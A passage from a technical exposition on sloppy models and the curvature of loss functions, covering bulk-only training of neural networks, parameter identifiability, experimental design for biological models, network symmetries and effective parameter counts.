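The loss ½(100u² + 0.01v²) reproduces the paradox. At u = 0.01 and v = 1, the slope is 1 along u and 0.01 along v, so the stiff direction u holds 99.99% of the squared gradient. But u and v each contribute 0.005 to the excess loss. For a direction with curvature λ and displacement c from the minimum, the squared slope is λ²c² and the contribution to the loss is ½λc². The squared gradient therefore has an extra factor of λ, which is larger for stiff directions.

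Steps along u can therefore remove at most half of the excess loss, and large steps may remove none. At the edge, with η = 0.02, u jumps from 0.01 to −0.01 and back. The gradient along u and the loss both stay as large as before.

Noise has a similar effect when steps are smaller. Suppose η is 0.002 and the gradient along u has random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The true gradient would reduce u from 0.01 to 0.008 in one step, lowering the loss by 0.0018. The random error moves u by about 0.006, which raises the loss by 0.0018 on average. The two effects cancel, so u stays at a typical size of 0.01.

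Along v, the loss falls by only 0.0000002 per step, but these gains add up if there is little noise in that direction. After 50,000 steps, v has fallen to 37% of its starting value and its contribution to the loss has fallen to 14%. If the noise stops, as in full-batch training, u shrinks so fast that after about 21 steps the slope along v is larger than the slope along u.

The condition that Gur-Ari and colleagues attached to their inference fails. To first order, the loss should drop a lot along u, but the curvature or the noise cancels the drop. Song and colleagues describe the loss as a steep valley whose floor slopes down within the bulk subspace. In support of this picture, the weights barely moved from the switching point in dominant-only runs but moved steadily away from it in the other two.

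The valley picture may also explain why momentum and Adam speed up training. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update, here 0.9, to each new one. Song and colleagues defined an effective learning rate for each subspace by comparing the actual movement in it with the gradient. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training for the transformer, with nominal learning rates of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

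| Optimizer | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.664 |

The values for momentum are close to what a simple calculation gives. With momentum of 0.9 and a nominal rate of 0.01, the effective rate builds up to 0.1 if the gradient stays the same from step to step, and falls to about 0.005 if the gradient alternates in sign. Across the optimizers, a higher effective rate in the bulk subspace was associated with faster training, but the rate in the dominant subspace was a poor predictor of speed.

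### Step-size conditions and separate scaling

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, work out when projected steps raise or lower the loss. They study a quadratic loss in which the gradient noise along eigendirection i has variance σᵢ². If the steps stay within one subspace, the expected loss falls only when

η < 2Σλᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σλᵢσᵢ²),

where the sums run over that subspace. For u in the example, the threshold is 2/(100 + 900) = 0.002, the learning rate at which the gain and the noise cancelled. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, as it is for a model that matches its data, the threshold for v is 20. Any learning rate between 0.002 and 20 therefore makes dominant-only steps raise the loss on average and bulk-only steps lower it. (A run that also updates u must stay below 0.02 to avoid diverging.)

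Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists if the gap in curvature is large enough and the loss has not yet converged. They also simulated a loss with 500 parameters, 50 of them in the dominant subspace. The dominant subspace's share of the squared gradient first fell, then rose to a steady level. That level came closer to 1 as the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues widened.

Their formula for the steady level shows that the type of noise matters too. For small steps, each direction's share of the squared gradient is proportional to λᵢσᵢ², where λᵢ is the curvature and σᵢ² is the noise variance. With ten directions of curvature 100 and 270,000 of curvature 0.01, the ten stiff directions hold only 27% of the squared gradient if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but 99.97% if its variance is proportional to the curvature. These numbers are only a rough guide to real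 networks, because the theory assumes that the dominant subspace makes up a fixed share of all directions, unlike ten directions among hundreds of thousands.

In an experiment reported in *BSFA* (2025), the researchers ran SGD for 4,000 steps, then multiplied the dominant and bulk parts of the update by separate factors instead of removing one part. Changing the dominant factor barely affected training speed, though smaller values made training smoother. Changing the bulk factor affected speed markedly. This agrees with the valley picture, in which larger steps along the floor speed up progress, while larger steps across the valley increase oscillation.

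Removing the dominant part altogether is riskier. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* switched to bulk-only updates after a period of ordinary training, whereas *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) uses them from the first step. Its runs often diverged early at larger learning rates, probably because bulk-only updates cannot pull the parameters back when they drift up the valley walls. If so, the dominant part of the update is useful because it keeps the parameters near the floor, even though it makes no lasting progress. In the same experiments, the dominant subspace could be up to 100 steps out of date with a negligible effect on learning, which supports the other finding of Gur-Ari and colleagues, that the subspace changes slowly.

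The split also appears when several machines share the training. In local SGD, each worker trains its own copy of the network for a while before the workers average their parameters. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) applies the projections to the averaged updates. Dominant-only training stalled or diverged, while bulk-only training closely matched the ordinary method and was sometimes slightly faster.

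These results don't rule out training in a small subspace of another kind. Song and colleagues point to work by Tao Li and others, who trained ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Li's group chose the dimensions by applying principal component analysis to weights saved during an earlier training run. In the two-parameter example, this analysis would pick v, along which the parameters travel far, rather than u, along which they only jump back and forth.

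### The training Jacobian and a different bulk

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, use "bulk" for a different set of directions from the one used in successful bulk-only training. Their finding that networks could not learn when training was confined to a "bulk" subspace therefore only seems to contradict that success.

The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. Its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks small changes to the starting point. On a quadratic loss, the singular value for eigendirection i after T steps of gradient descent is |1 − ηλᵢ|ᵀ. For v in the example, with η = 0.01, the singular value is 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after 100,000. For a completely flat direction, it is always 1.

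Belrose and Scherlis define the bulk as the directions with singular values very close to 1. Changes along these directions survive training almost unaltered. By this definition, v would eventually leave the bulk as training continued. But v always belongs to the bulk subspace of the Hessian, because it is less stiff than u.

They computed the full Jacobian for a network with 4,810 parameters that classifies small images of digits. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. Roughly 500 were clearly larger, which can happen because the loss is not convex, and the rest were smaller. They then restricted training to a subspace fixed at the start. When they chose the directions with singular values closest to 1, training failed unless they allowed about 4,000 directions, which is more than the 3,000 or so with values extremely close to 1. Training was effective with about 300 of the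 directions with the smallest singular values, or with about 1,000 of those with the largest.

In a network of this size with ten classes, the Hessian's bulk subspace would have 4,800 dimensions, enough to include nearly all the directions that training uses as well as thousands that it doesn't. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the loss falls mainly along directions that are less stiff than the top ten but not so flat that training never moves the parameters along them. The comparison is not exact, because Song and colleagues recomputed their subspaces from the Hessian at each step, while the training Jacobian covers a whole run. Projecting updates onto successive bands of Hessian eigendirections, such as the 11th to the 100th and the 101st to the 1,000th, would show more precisely which directions reduce the loss and whether these become sloppier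 as training continues.

The directions in which training barely changes the weights depend mainly on the inputs. Belrose and Scherlis found similar bulks with different random starting points and with shuffled labels, but the bulk almost disappeared when they replaced the images with white noise. Moving the trained weights along a bulk direction had virtually no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, but it changed predictions for white-noise images about as much as a move in any other direction did.

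## Which parameters the data can identify

As the white-noise test illustrates, one kind of data may not determine a combination of parameters that another kind would. Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability, and they distinguish limits due to the model from limits due to noise.

### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if complete, noise-free data would determine its value uniquely. It is practically identifiable if the available noisy data determine its value precisely enough to be useful.

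Suppose a detector records the signal sAe^(−kt) from a radioactive sample, where A is the initial amount of the substance, k is its decay rate and s is the unknown sensitivity of the detector. A perfect record determines k and the product sA, but not s and A separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the curve unchanged. So k is structurally identifiable, but s and A are not. To test larger models, *Sloppy models can be identifiable* expands the observed outputs as a series in time and checks whether the coefficients determine the parameters.

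That paper also distinguishes global from local identifiability. If a model's output is θ² and perfect data give 4, θ can be 2 or −2, so it is not globally identifiable. It is still locally identifiable, because no other value close to 2 fits.

In the Michaelis–Menten model of an enzyme, k and [E] are also structurally unidentifiable. The constant K is structurally identifiable, but not practically identifiable from measurements at high [S]. A prior, which expresses beliefs about the parameters held before seeing the data, can hide this. Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues gave K a prior centred far from the value they had used to generate the data, and the fitted distribution for K reproduced this wrong prior. When they computed stiffness from the spread of the fitted distribution, K appeared to be the stiffest parameter. When they separated the contribution of the data from that of the prior,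 the stiffest combination was k[E] again. A narrow range for a parameter therefore does not by itself show that the data identified it.

### The Cramér–Rao bound

Curvature sets a limit on precision. Suppose that N independent observations each carry Fisher information F, so that the total is NF, and consider an estimate of the parameters that is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Let ĉᵢ be its component along eigendirection i. The slope of the log-likelihood along the same direction, called the score, averages zero at the true parameters and has variance Nλᵢ. If the true parameters move a little along the eigendirection, the average of ĉᵢ must move by the same amount, and this forces the covariance between ĉᵢ and the score to equal 1. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so

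variance of ĉᵢ ≥ 1/(Nλᵢ).

This is the Cramér–Rao bound for one eigendirection. With enough data and a correct, well-behaved model, the uncertainty in the best-fit parameters comes close to this bound. The table shows what the bound implies.

| Eigenvalue per observation | Smallest standard error with 10,000 observations | Observations needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 100 |
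| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 0 | no finite value | no number suffices |

A combination of parameters with a tiny eigenvalue takes a lot of data to estimate, but only if the eigenvalue is exactly zero can no amount of the same kind of data determine it. For a single parameter, the lower bound on the variance of its estimate is that parameter's diagonal entry in the inverse of NF. In the two-parameter example with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the variance of the estimate of a is at least 50/N. If b were already known, the bound would be 0.02/N.

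A zero eigenvalue makes a parameter unidentifiable if it persists along a curve on which every prediction stays the same. A zero at one isolated point is less serious. If the output is θ³ and the true θ is 0, the slope and the Fisher information are both zero, but the output still determines θ. With noise of unit variance, a million observations fix the output to within about 0.001, and therefore θ to within about 0.1, the cube root of 0.001. This estimate is biased near zero, so the Cramér–Rao bound for unbiased estimators does not apply to it. A Hessian without zero eigenvalues guarantees only local identifiability, because it measures curvature at a single point. If the output is θ², for example, the Hessian at θ = 2 has no zero eigenvalue, but θ = −2 fits the data equally well.

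Identifiability depends on the size of the smallest eigenvalues, whereas sloppiness depends on how widely the eigenvalues are spread. If the parameters are on a logarithmic scale and the total information has eigenvalues 10¹⁰, 10⁷ and 10⁴, the eigenvalues span a factor of a million, but even the sloppiest parameter combination is known to about 1%. If the eigenvalues are instead 0.02 and 0.01, the model is not sloppy, but both combinations are uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

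### Can better experiments cure sloppiness?

After surveying 17 models, Gutenkunst and colleagues advised modellers to focus on the quality of predictions rather than the quality of parameter values. Many biologists took this to mean that nobody could estimate the parameters of such models, and several groups objected.

*Sloppy models can be identifiable* bases its objection on six sloppy models, including the PC12 model, all of which were at least locally structurally identifiable. One describes a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. When the researchers simulated 56 measurements of only the first and last substances, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. Spreading the same number of measurements over all 14 substances reduced the span to about six. After they added experiments designed to be informative, the average confidence interval was 4.7%, although the model was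 still sloppy.

A narrower spectrum is not the right goal, because experiments that give a wider one can determine the parameters better. For a network of six genes, the same researchers compared a set of experiments chosen to make the eigenvalues as equal as possible with one chosen to make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. The first set gave a spread of about 50,000 and the second 1.2 million, but the second gave narrower confidence intervals, averaging 17% instead of 23%.

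In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the PC12 model. Each combined doses of EGF and NGF with up to three proteins whose levels they raised or lowered a hundredfold. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 eigendirections to within 10%. They then added experiments one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most in combination with those already chosen. Five were enough to determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. Twenty experiments were not enough when chosen at random or by how much each revealed alone. Varying only the doses of the two growth factors never determined more than 25 directions.

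The enzyme model shows why combinations work so well. Write V for the product k[E]. At high [S] the rate is V, and at low [S] it is proportional to V/K. Let one experiment measure V and another V/K, each with a 10% error. In terms of ln V and ln K, the information matrices are

100 × (1, 0; 0, 0) and 100 × (1, −1; −1, 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each has a zero eigenvalue, so neither experiment can determine both constants. Their sum has eigenvalues of about 262 and 38, which fixes V to about 10% and K to about 14%. Apgar and colleagues found the same mechanism in the PC12 model. Many of its enzymes normally work at low [S], and some of the chosen experiments pushed them towards saturation.

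The simulations assumed complete time courses for every molecule, which no laboratory can record. In *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, Ricky Chachra, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna pointed out that part of the gain came from a much larger effective number of data points. This weakens the claim that five experiments are practical, but not the comparison with random experiments, which had the same advantage.

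Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, went further and tried to remove the spread in the Hessian's eigenvalues. They started from the sensitivity matrix, which has a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter. The Hessian at a good fit is the transpose of this matrix times the matrix itself. For 30 parameters and 100 measurements, a matrix of independent random entries gave eigenvalues that spanned only one order of magnitude. Making neighbouring rows similar, as happens when someone measures a slowly changing quantity at closely spaced times, widened the span to about four orders of magnitude. Using blocks of similar rows and setting most entries to zero widened it to about six, with the eigenvalues spread fairly evenly.

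They then chose from 53,040 possible measurements of a gene network with 29 parameters. The best set had 54 measurements, and its spectrum spanned only 1.74 orders of magnitude. However, they rescaled every row to the same length, reasoning that repeating a measurement reduces its error. A measurement with a hundredth of the sensitivity of another needs 10,000 times as many repeats to match it, so achieving this narrow spectrum in an experiment would take a large number of repeats. They also used the true parameter values to choose the measurements.

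Tönsing and colleagues conclude that sloppiness is not a general property of such models. This is consistent with the theorems about hyper-ribbons, because those theorems concern smooth curves in one or a few variables, and a design that takes single points from many differently perturbed cells does not sample one smooth curve.

### When the model is only approximate

All these studies fitted a model to data generated by that same model. Apgar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions would be good only if the model's structure were accurate enough. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) tests what happens when the structure is not accurate enough.

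They built a more detailed version of the PC12 model to stand in for reality. It replaces each Michaelis–Menten formula with the steps the formula approximates, in which the enzyme binds its target and then releases the product. This raises the number of parameters from 48 to 70. They fitted the detailed model to data like those of the original study and chose rates for which the simpler formula should cause errors of at most 10% in any single reaction. They then simulated the five chosen experiments with the detailed model and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

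The simpler model did not fit the data well. With about 7,000 data points, a good model should have had a sum of squared errors of about 7,000, with each error measured in units of the noise, but the sum was never below 96,000. The model's own errors were 3.7 times as large as the measurement noise. When these errors were taken into account, the parameters were still known to within about 40%, but the predictions were so uncertain that they covered almost the whole possible range. The detailed model had about 60 eigenvalues above 1 in these experiments, which suggests that the simpler model's 48 parameters were too few to describe them. By making sloppy combinations matter, the experiments had also made details matter that the simpler model leaves out.

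White and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on how mouse intestinal cells survive two unequal doses of radiation. A model of DNA repair with six parameters fitted the first 19 experiments reasonably well and reproduced the finding that survival depends on whether the larger dose comes first. After they added experiments chosen to constrain the parameters, for a total of 35, the estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the noise, and the model no longer reproduced the effect of dose order.

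They conclude that forcing a sloppy model's parameters to be identifiable can make the model less predictive, which is too strong as a general rule. The effect of dose order was already in the first data set, so the model stopped fitting a known effect rather than failing to predict a new one. The new experiments also usefully showed that the model was wrong. But the result undermines the hope that a few clever experiments will give the true rate constants. If a model omits relevant reactions, a parameter estimate may be precise only because the parameter is compensating for them.

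### Curvature depends on coordinates

Eigenvalues also depend on the choice of coordinates, as the orthogonal polynomial example showed. If the old parameters θ are a function of new parameters φ, the Fisher matrix F becomes JᵀFJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to φ.

In a ReLU network, rescaling the parameters can change the Hessian's eigenvalues without changing the architecture. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive number α multiplies the inputs to its ReLU units by α, and therefore their outputs too. Dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels this factor, so the network computes exactly the same function.

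Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α changes the curvatures. A shift in the first layer's weights must now be α times as large to have the same effect, so the curvature within that layer falls by a factor of α², and the curvature within the next layer rises by the same factor. If the greatest curvature in each layer was 1, choosing α = 10 makes it 0.01 in the first and 100 in the second. The network's sharpness, meaning its greatest curvature overall, is at least as large as that of any layer, so it grows without limit as α increases. It cannot fall without limit, because the product of the two layers' greatest curvatures stays the same. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this argument against the idea that low sharpness by itself explains why a network generalizes well.

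Changing coordinates does not alter the predictions or the model manifold, including its widths. White and colleagues use this to separate real freedom in the parameters from artifacts of the coordinates. A small eigenvalue may only reflect a poor choice of units, whereas a narrow width means that some parameter combination can go to infinity with hardly any effect on the predictions. Where the gradient of the loss is zero, the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of the Hessian also stay the same. If g is the gradient of a prediction with respect to the parameters, the lower bound on the prediction's variance, gᵀ(NF)⁻¹g, is the same in any coordinates because the factors of J cancel.

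A comparison between the data and a prior can also stay the same when the parameters are redefined. If a matrix P describes the information in a Gaussian prior, a linear change of parameters turns P into JᵀPJ and F into JᵀFJ. This leaves the eigenvalues of P⁻¹F unchanged, and they measure how strongly the data constrain each parameter combination relative to the prior.

The raw eigenvalues still matter for gradient descent, because its steps depend on the coordinates used, but they are not enough to show that a parameter is unimportant.

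### Exact symmetries of networks

Every ReLU network has two symmetries, rescaling and permutation. Permutation swaps hidden units together with all their connections, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. A hidden weight that differs between units is therefore not globally identifiable. Permutation alone would still allow local identifiability, because the equivalent networks are separate points, but rescaling prevents it by giving each hidden unit a continuous curve of equivalent weights.

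Beyond these symmetries, the function can reveal a great deal. Take a network with one input and one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ).

The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer consists of straight pieces. Unit i bends the graph at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and changes the slope there by vᵢ|wᵢ|. If all the bends are at different places, the exact graph determines the location and slope change for every unit. The slope at the far left, where only units with negative wᵢ are active, usually determines the signs of the wᵢ. The graph does not determine the order of the units or how each product vᵢ|wᵢ| is split between vᵢ and wᵢ.

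Deep networks are harder to analyze, but similar theorems exist. In 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert constructed ReLU networks whose functions determine all their weights up to permutation and rescaling. The layers of these networks never get wider from input to output. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in the same year how to recover many deep ReLU networks from the places where their outputs bend. In 2023, Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and Rolnick proved that weights with no symmetries besides permutation and rescaling exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Their experiments suggested that random networks are more likely to have extra symmetries when they are deeper, and less likely when they are wider.

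These results assume that the network's exact output is available for any input, but data cover only some inputs. If the bend of a unit in the one-input network lies outside the range of the data, the unit contributes either nothing or a straight line within that range. In the first case, small changes to its three parameters do not affect the fit. In the second, the contributions of several such units add up to a single line, and the data determine only its slope and height. The training loss can then be exactly flat along some directions in parameter space, even when the parameters are identifiable under the theorems.

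The exact symmetries account for only a small part of the flatness in a trained network. A classifier with 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units and ten classes has 79,510 parameters. Rescaling gives it 100 flat directions. It has another 101 because adding the same numbers to the weights and bias of every class leaves its predictions unchanged. These 201 directions make up 0.25% of the total.

Transformers have more of this freedom. Each attention head compares tokens using queries and keys, two lists of numbers that affect the result only through their dot products. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by the transpose of its inverse therefore leaves the result unchanged. With 64 numbers per list, this gives 4,096 flat directions, and a similar freedom in how the head passes on information gives 4,096 more. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so about 1.2 million of its 124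 million directions, or roughly 1%, are exactly flat for this reason.

These weight symmetries also cannot explain the repeated eigenvalues that Arjevani found in small networks. The repetition occurs even within the Hessian blocks of single layers, and rescaling cannot explain it there because rescaling always involves two adjacent layers. Most of the freedom in a network's parameters must therefore come from the data or from approximate symmetries.

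### Near-optimal performance with widely varying parameters

Approximate freedom can be very large, and Bauer and colleagues calculate how large. They imagine a population of systems, such as cells or networks, whose parameters vary as widely as possible while their average performance stays at a given level. "As widely as possible" means that the distribution of parameters has the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. That distribution is proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the excess loss and T is a constant that sets the average performance. (With T = 1, this is the rule by which Brown and colleagues drew their 704 versions of the PC12 model.)

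Near the optimum, L = ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ². The position cᵢ along each eigendirection then follows a bell curve with variance T/λᵢ and adds T/2 to the average loss, whether the direction is stiff or sloppy. With K parameters, the average excess loss is KT/2 and the entropy is

S = ½ Σ ln(2πeT/λᵢ).

Solving for T and substituting gives

average excess loss = (K/4πe) λ_g e^(2S/K),

where λ_g is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. If each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction of the one before, λ_g shrinks exponentially as K grows. The loss then approaches zero even though the entropy per parameter, S/K, stays the same.

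If we set both the stiffest eigenvalue and the geometric mean of the standard deviations along the eigendirections to 1, the average excess loss is Kλ_g/2.

| Number of parameters | All eigenvalues equal to 1 | Each eigenvalue a tenth of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.00016 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0000000032 |

The calculation assumes that the loss is quadratic even far from its minimum. In the sloppy case with ten parameters, the standard deviations range from 0.006 in the stiffest direction to 178 in the sloppiest, and few real losses stay quadratic over such a distance. Entropy also depends on the choice of coordinates, so comparing the entropies of models of different sizes makes sense only if their parameters have natural units.

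The result holds only if the spectrum keeps widening as parameters are added. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, with the kth proportional to k^(−s), the same formula gives an average loss proportional to K^(1−s). Meterez and colleagues measured exponents of 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian in a language model. As the network grew, the loss would hardly change with the first exponent and would rise slowly with the second. It would not vanish in either case, though the 94% of directions with eigenvalues below the measured range could change that conclusion.

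The best evidence that real systems vary along sloppy directions comes from biology. Bauer and colleagues analysed a model of the neurons that pace a crab's feeding rhythm, with 20 parameters for the numbers of different channel proteins. The eigenvalues spanned a factor of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations of parameters could vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm. In a model of the human retina, randomly scattered light receptors collected only slightly less information than a perfect lattice, and real human receptors are irregular. In an insect's eye, the arrangement is nearly crystalline, because each receptor unit has its own lens and disorder would give many lenses the wrong size. Wide variation in a parameter is therefore poor evidence that evolution, or training, has failed to optimize the system.

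### What a single weight can mean

Identifiability is about whether the data required a network's weights to take the values they did, or whether another training run could have reached the same predictions with different values. Anyone with the network's file can read every weight exactly, but that doesn't show whether the data required those values.

The exact symmetries rule out some interpretations of individual parameters. The size of one weight into a ReLU unit means nothing by itself, because rescaling can make it arbitrarily small while the unit's outgoing weights grow to match. Rescaling does not change the point where the unit switches on or the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so these are better candidates for interpretation. Permutation and rescaling also keep each unit intact, so it makes sense to ask which inputs a unit responds to. The same is not true of the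 individual entries of a query or key in GPT-2, because the symmetry there mixes them freely. Only the dot products of queries and keys have a meaning that does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Because of sloppiness, networks that differ in these unchanging quantities can also make nearly the same predictions. To test whether the data determine a weight, one has to change it, hold it at the new value, refit all the others and see whether the loss recovers. Statisticians call this procedure profile likelihood. Changing the weight while the others stay fixed cannot settle the question, for the same reason that one-at-a-time tests were misleading in the PC12 model.

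## When predictions are reliable although parameters are not

Even if a weight can take many values across refits, the network's answers may hardly depend on which value it has. Some answers depend on it more than others, and for small errors one can calculate how much from the curvature of the loss.

### How parameter errors reach a prediction

Let y be any quantity that a model predicts, and let gᵢ be the slope of y along eigendirection i. If the fitted parameters miss the true ones by a small distance cᵢ along each eigendirection, the prediction is wrong by Σ gᵢcᵢ. With N observations and a correct model, these distances are uncorrelated and have variance 1/(Nλᵢ), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for one observation. Uncorrelated variances add, so

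variance of y = (1/N) Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ.

In the two-parameter example, the eigenvalues are 100 for the stiff direction u and 0.01 for the sloppy direction v. With 10,000 observations, a prediction of a + b, which is √2 times u, has variance 2/(10,000 × 100) and standard error 0.0014. A prediction of a − b, which is √2 times v, has variance 2/(10,000 × 0.01) and standard error 0.14. The parameters a and b each have a standard error of about 0.07. The prediction of a + b is therefore about fifty times more precise than the estimate of either parameter, while the prediction of a − b is less precise than both estimates.

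Even a slight dependence on v matters. If a prediction's slope along v is a hundredth of its slope along u, the two directions contribute equally to its variance.

Sloppy models can still predict well because the slopes and the eigenvalues are related. For squared error with noise of unit variance, λᵢ is the average of gᵢ² over the training inputs, where gᵢ is now the slope of the model's output. Averaging the variance over those inputs therefore turns every term gᵢ²/λᵢ into 1, and a model with K parameters has

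average variance = K/N.

The stiffest and sloppiest directions each contribute 1/N, because the parameters are most uncertain along the directions that change the outputs least, and on average the two effects cancel.

### Sloppy for one set of inputs, stiff for another

The cancellation holds only for inputs like those in the training data. Let λ′ᵢ be the average of gᵢ² over a new set of inputs. The average variance of the predictions is then (1/N) Σ λ′ᵢ/λᵢ, which can be far larger than K/N if the outputs on the new inputs respond to a sloppy direction.

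The earlier linear model of two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.99 has eigenvalues of 1.99 for the sum of the weights and 0.01 for their difference. On images like the training images, the average prediction variance is 2/N. On images whose pixels have the same variance but no correlation, λ′ is 1 in both directions and the average prediction variance is 100.5/N, about fifty times as large. The fitted weights are the same in both cases, but predictions on the uncorrelated images are more sensitive to errors in the difference between the weights.

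Extrapolation can be much less reliable than prediction within the range of the data. If we fit a polynomial with three coefficients to N observations spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the average variance of its predictions within that interval is 3/N. At x = 2 the variance is 873/N, so the standard error is 17 times as large as the typical one inside the interval. With five coefficients, it is 437 times as large. Legendre coordinates make every eigenvalue equal but give the same numbers. Equal eigenvalues therefore don't prevent bad extrapolation, and predictions within the interval can be reliable despite a sloppy spectrum.

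In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. They then moved the trained weights along random combinations of the 500 least curved eigendirections, by half the length of the weight vector, and the network still assigned every point to the same class. A shift about a hundred times smaller along the three stiffest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

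A direction that leaves every training prediction unchanged can still change predictions on new inputs. If two pixels were always equal in training, the training data don't constrain the difference between their weights, but that difference will affect the prediction for any image in which the pixels differ. The inputs in the spiral experiment lay in the region that the training points covered, so the white-noise images that Belrose and Scherlis used were a harsher test.

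### The effective number of parameters

The variance formula divides by zero when a direction is completely flat, and it can be inaccurate when λᵢ is merely small. Gutenkunst and colleagues found a partial remedy in their models of cells. When they added prior information about each parameter's plausible range, the formula gave uncertainties comparable to those from full sampling. The prior limits movement along sloppy directions, much as the higher-order terms that the formula neglects do.

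Suppose that before seeing any data we expect each parameter to lie within about 1/√α of some central value. The number α is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance. The data add a precision of Nλᵢ along eigendirection i, so the variance falls from 1/α to 1/(Nλᵢ + α). The fraction of the prior variance that the data remove is Nλᵢ/(Nλᵢ + α). Adding up these fractions gives

effective number of parameters = Σ Nλᵢ/(Nλᵢ + α).

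David MacKay applied this count, the effective number of parameters, to neural networks in 1992. Its usual form is Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss summed, not averaged, over the data. A direction counts as 0.99 if the data constrain it a hundred times more strongly than the prior does, 0.5 if both constrain it equally, and 0.01 if the data constrain it a hundred times less strongly. With the prior included, the average variance of predictions on inputs like the training data is this count divided by N, instead of K/N.

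For a sloppy spectrum the count is small and grows slowly. Let the data constrain the stiffest direction a million times more strongly than the prior, and let each eigenvalue be a tenth of the one before. The first seven terms are then close to 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.99, 0.91 and 0.5, and the later ones quickly vanish. The total is 6.5, whether the model has 20 parameters or 20 million. With ten times as much data it rises to 7.5. For a general geometric spectrum, in which each eigenvalue is e^(−c) times the one before, the total is roughly

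½ + ln(Nλ₁/α)/c.

Suppose instead that the spectrum follows a power law, with the kth eigenvalue proportional to 1/k. This is close to what Meterez and colleagues measured for the Gauss–Newton matrix of a language model with 168 million parameters. If the data again constrain the stiffest direction a million times more strongly than the prior does, they outweigh the prior in a million directions, but the effective number of parameters is 5.1 million. More than four fifths of that total comes from directions in which the prior is stronger, each adding a little, so an estimate based only on the largest eigenvalues would miss most of it.

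This matters for the best-known application to networks, which concerns double descent, the tendency of test error to fall, then rise, then fall again as a network gets wider. Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among the networks wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, wider ones had fewer effective parameters, and this count followed the test loss closely even though it was calculated only from training data.

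Maddox and colleagues computed only the 100 largest eigenvalues, about the number of outliers expected from 100 classes. Their count therefore mostly measures the size of the outliers, which shrink through the factor p(1 − p) as the network grows more confident. Wider networks may have had lower counts partly because they were more confident in their training labels. Maddox and colleagues also found the pattern in small networks for which they could compute every eigenvalue. This rules out the missing eigenvalues as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out confidence as an explanation.

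### A guarantee for new data

A small effective number of parameters can also help bound a model's error on new data. Yang and colleagues derive such a bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of randomly perturbed copies of a network.

The theory compares two distributions over the weights. The prior P must not depend on the training examples, and Yang and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on the initial weights, with variance 1/α in every direction. The posterior Q may depend on the examples. It is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with its own variance along each eigendirection. David McAllester's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

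test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))],

where KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The error of Q is the average error of networks drawn from Q, so the guarantee covers noisy copies of the trained network but not the trained network itself.

The next step is to decide how much noise to add along each direction. Wide noise makes Q resemble P and keeps the divergence small, but it also causes mistakes. To find the best compromise, Yang and colleagues replace the training error with the cross-entropy in base 2. This is never smaller than the error, because a wrong answer means that the right class had a probability of at most ½ and therefore a loss of at least 1. Near the trained weights they treat the loss as quadratic, so noise of variance s along direction i raises it by ½λᵢs. They also drop the square root and minimize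 the loss plus KL(Q, P)/(2(n − 1)). The part of this sum that depends on s is

½λᵢs + (αs − ln s)/(4(n − 1)),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

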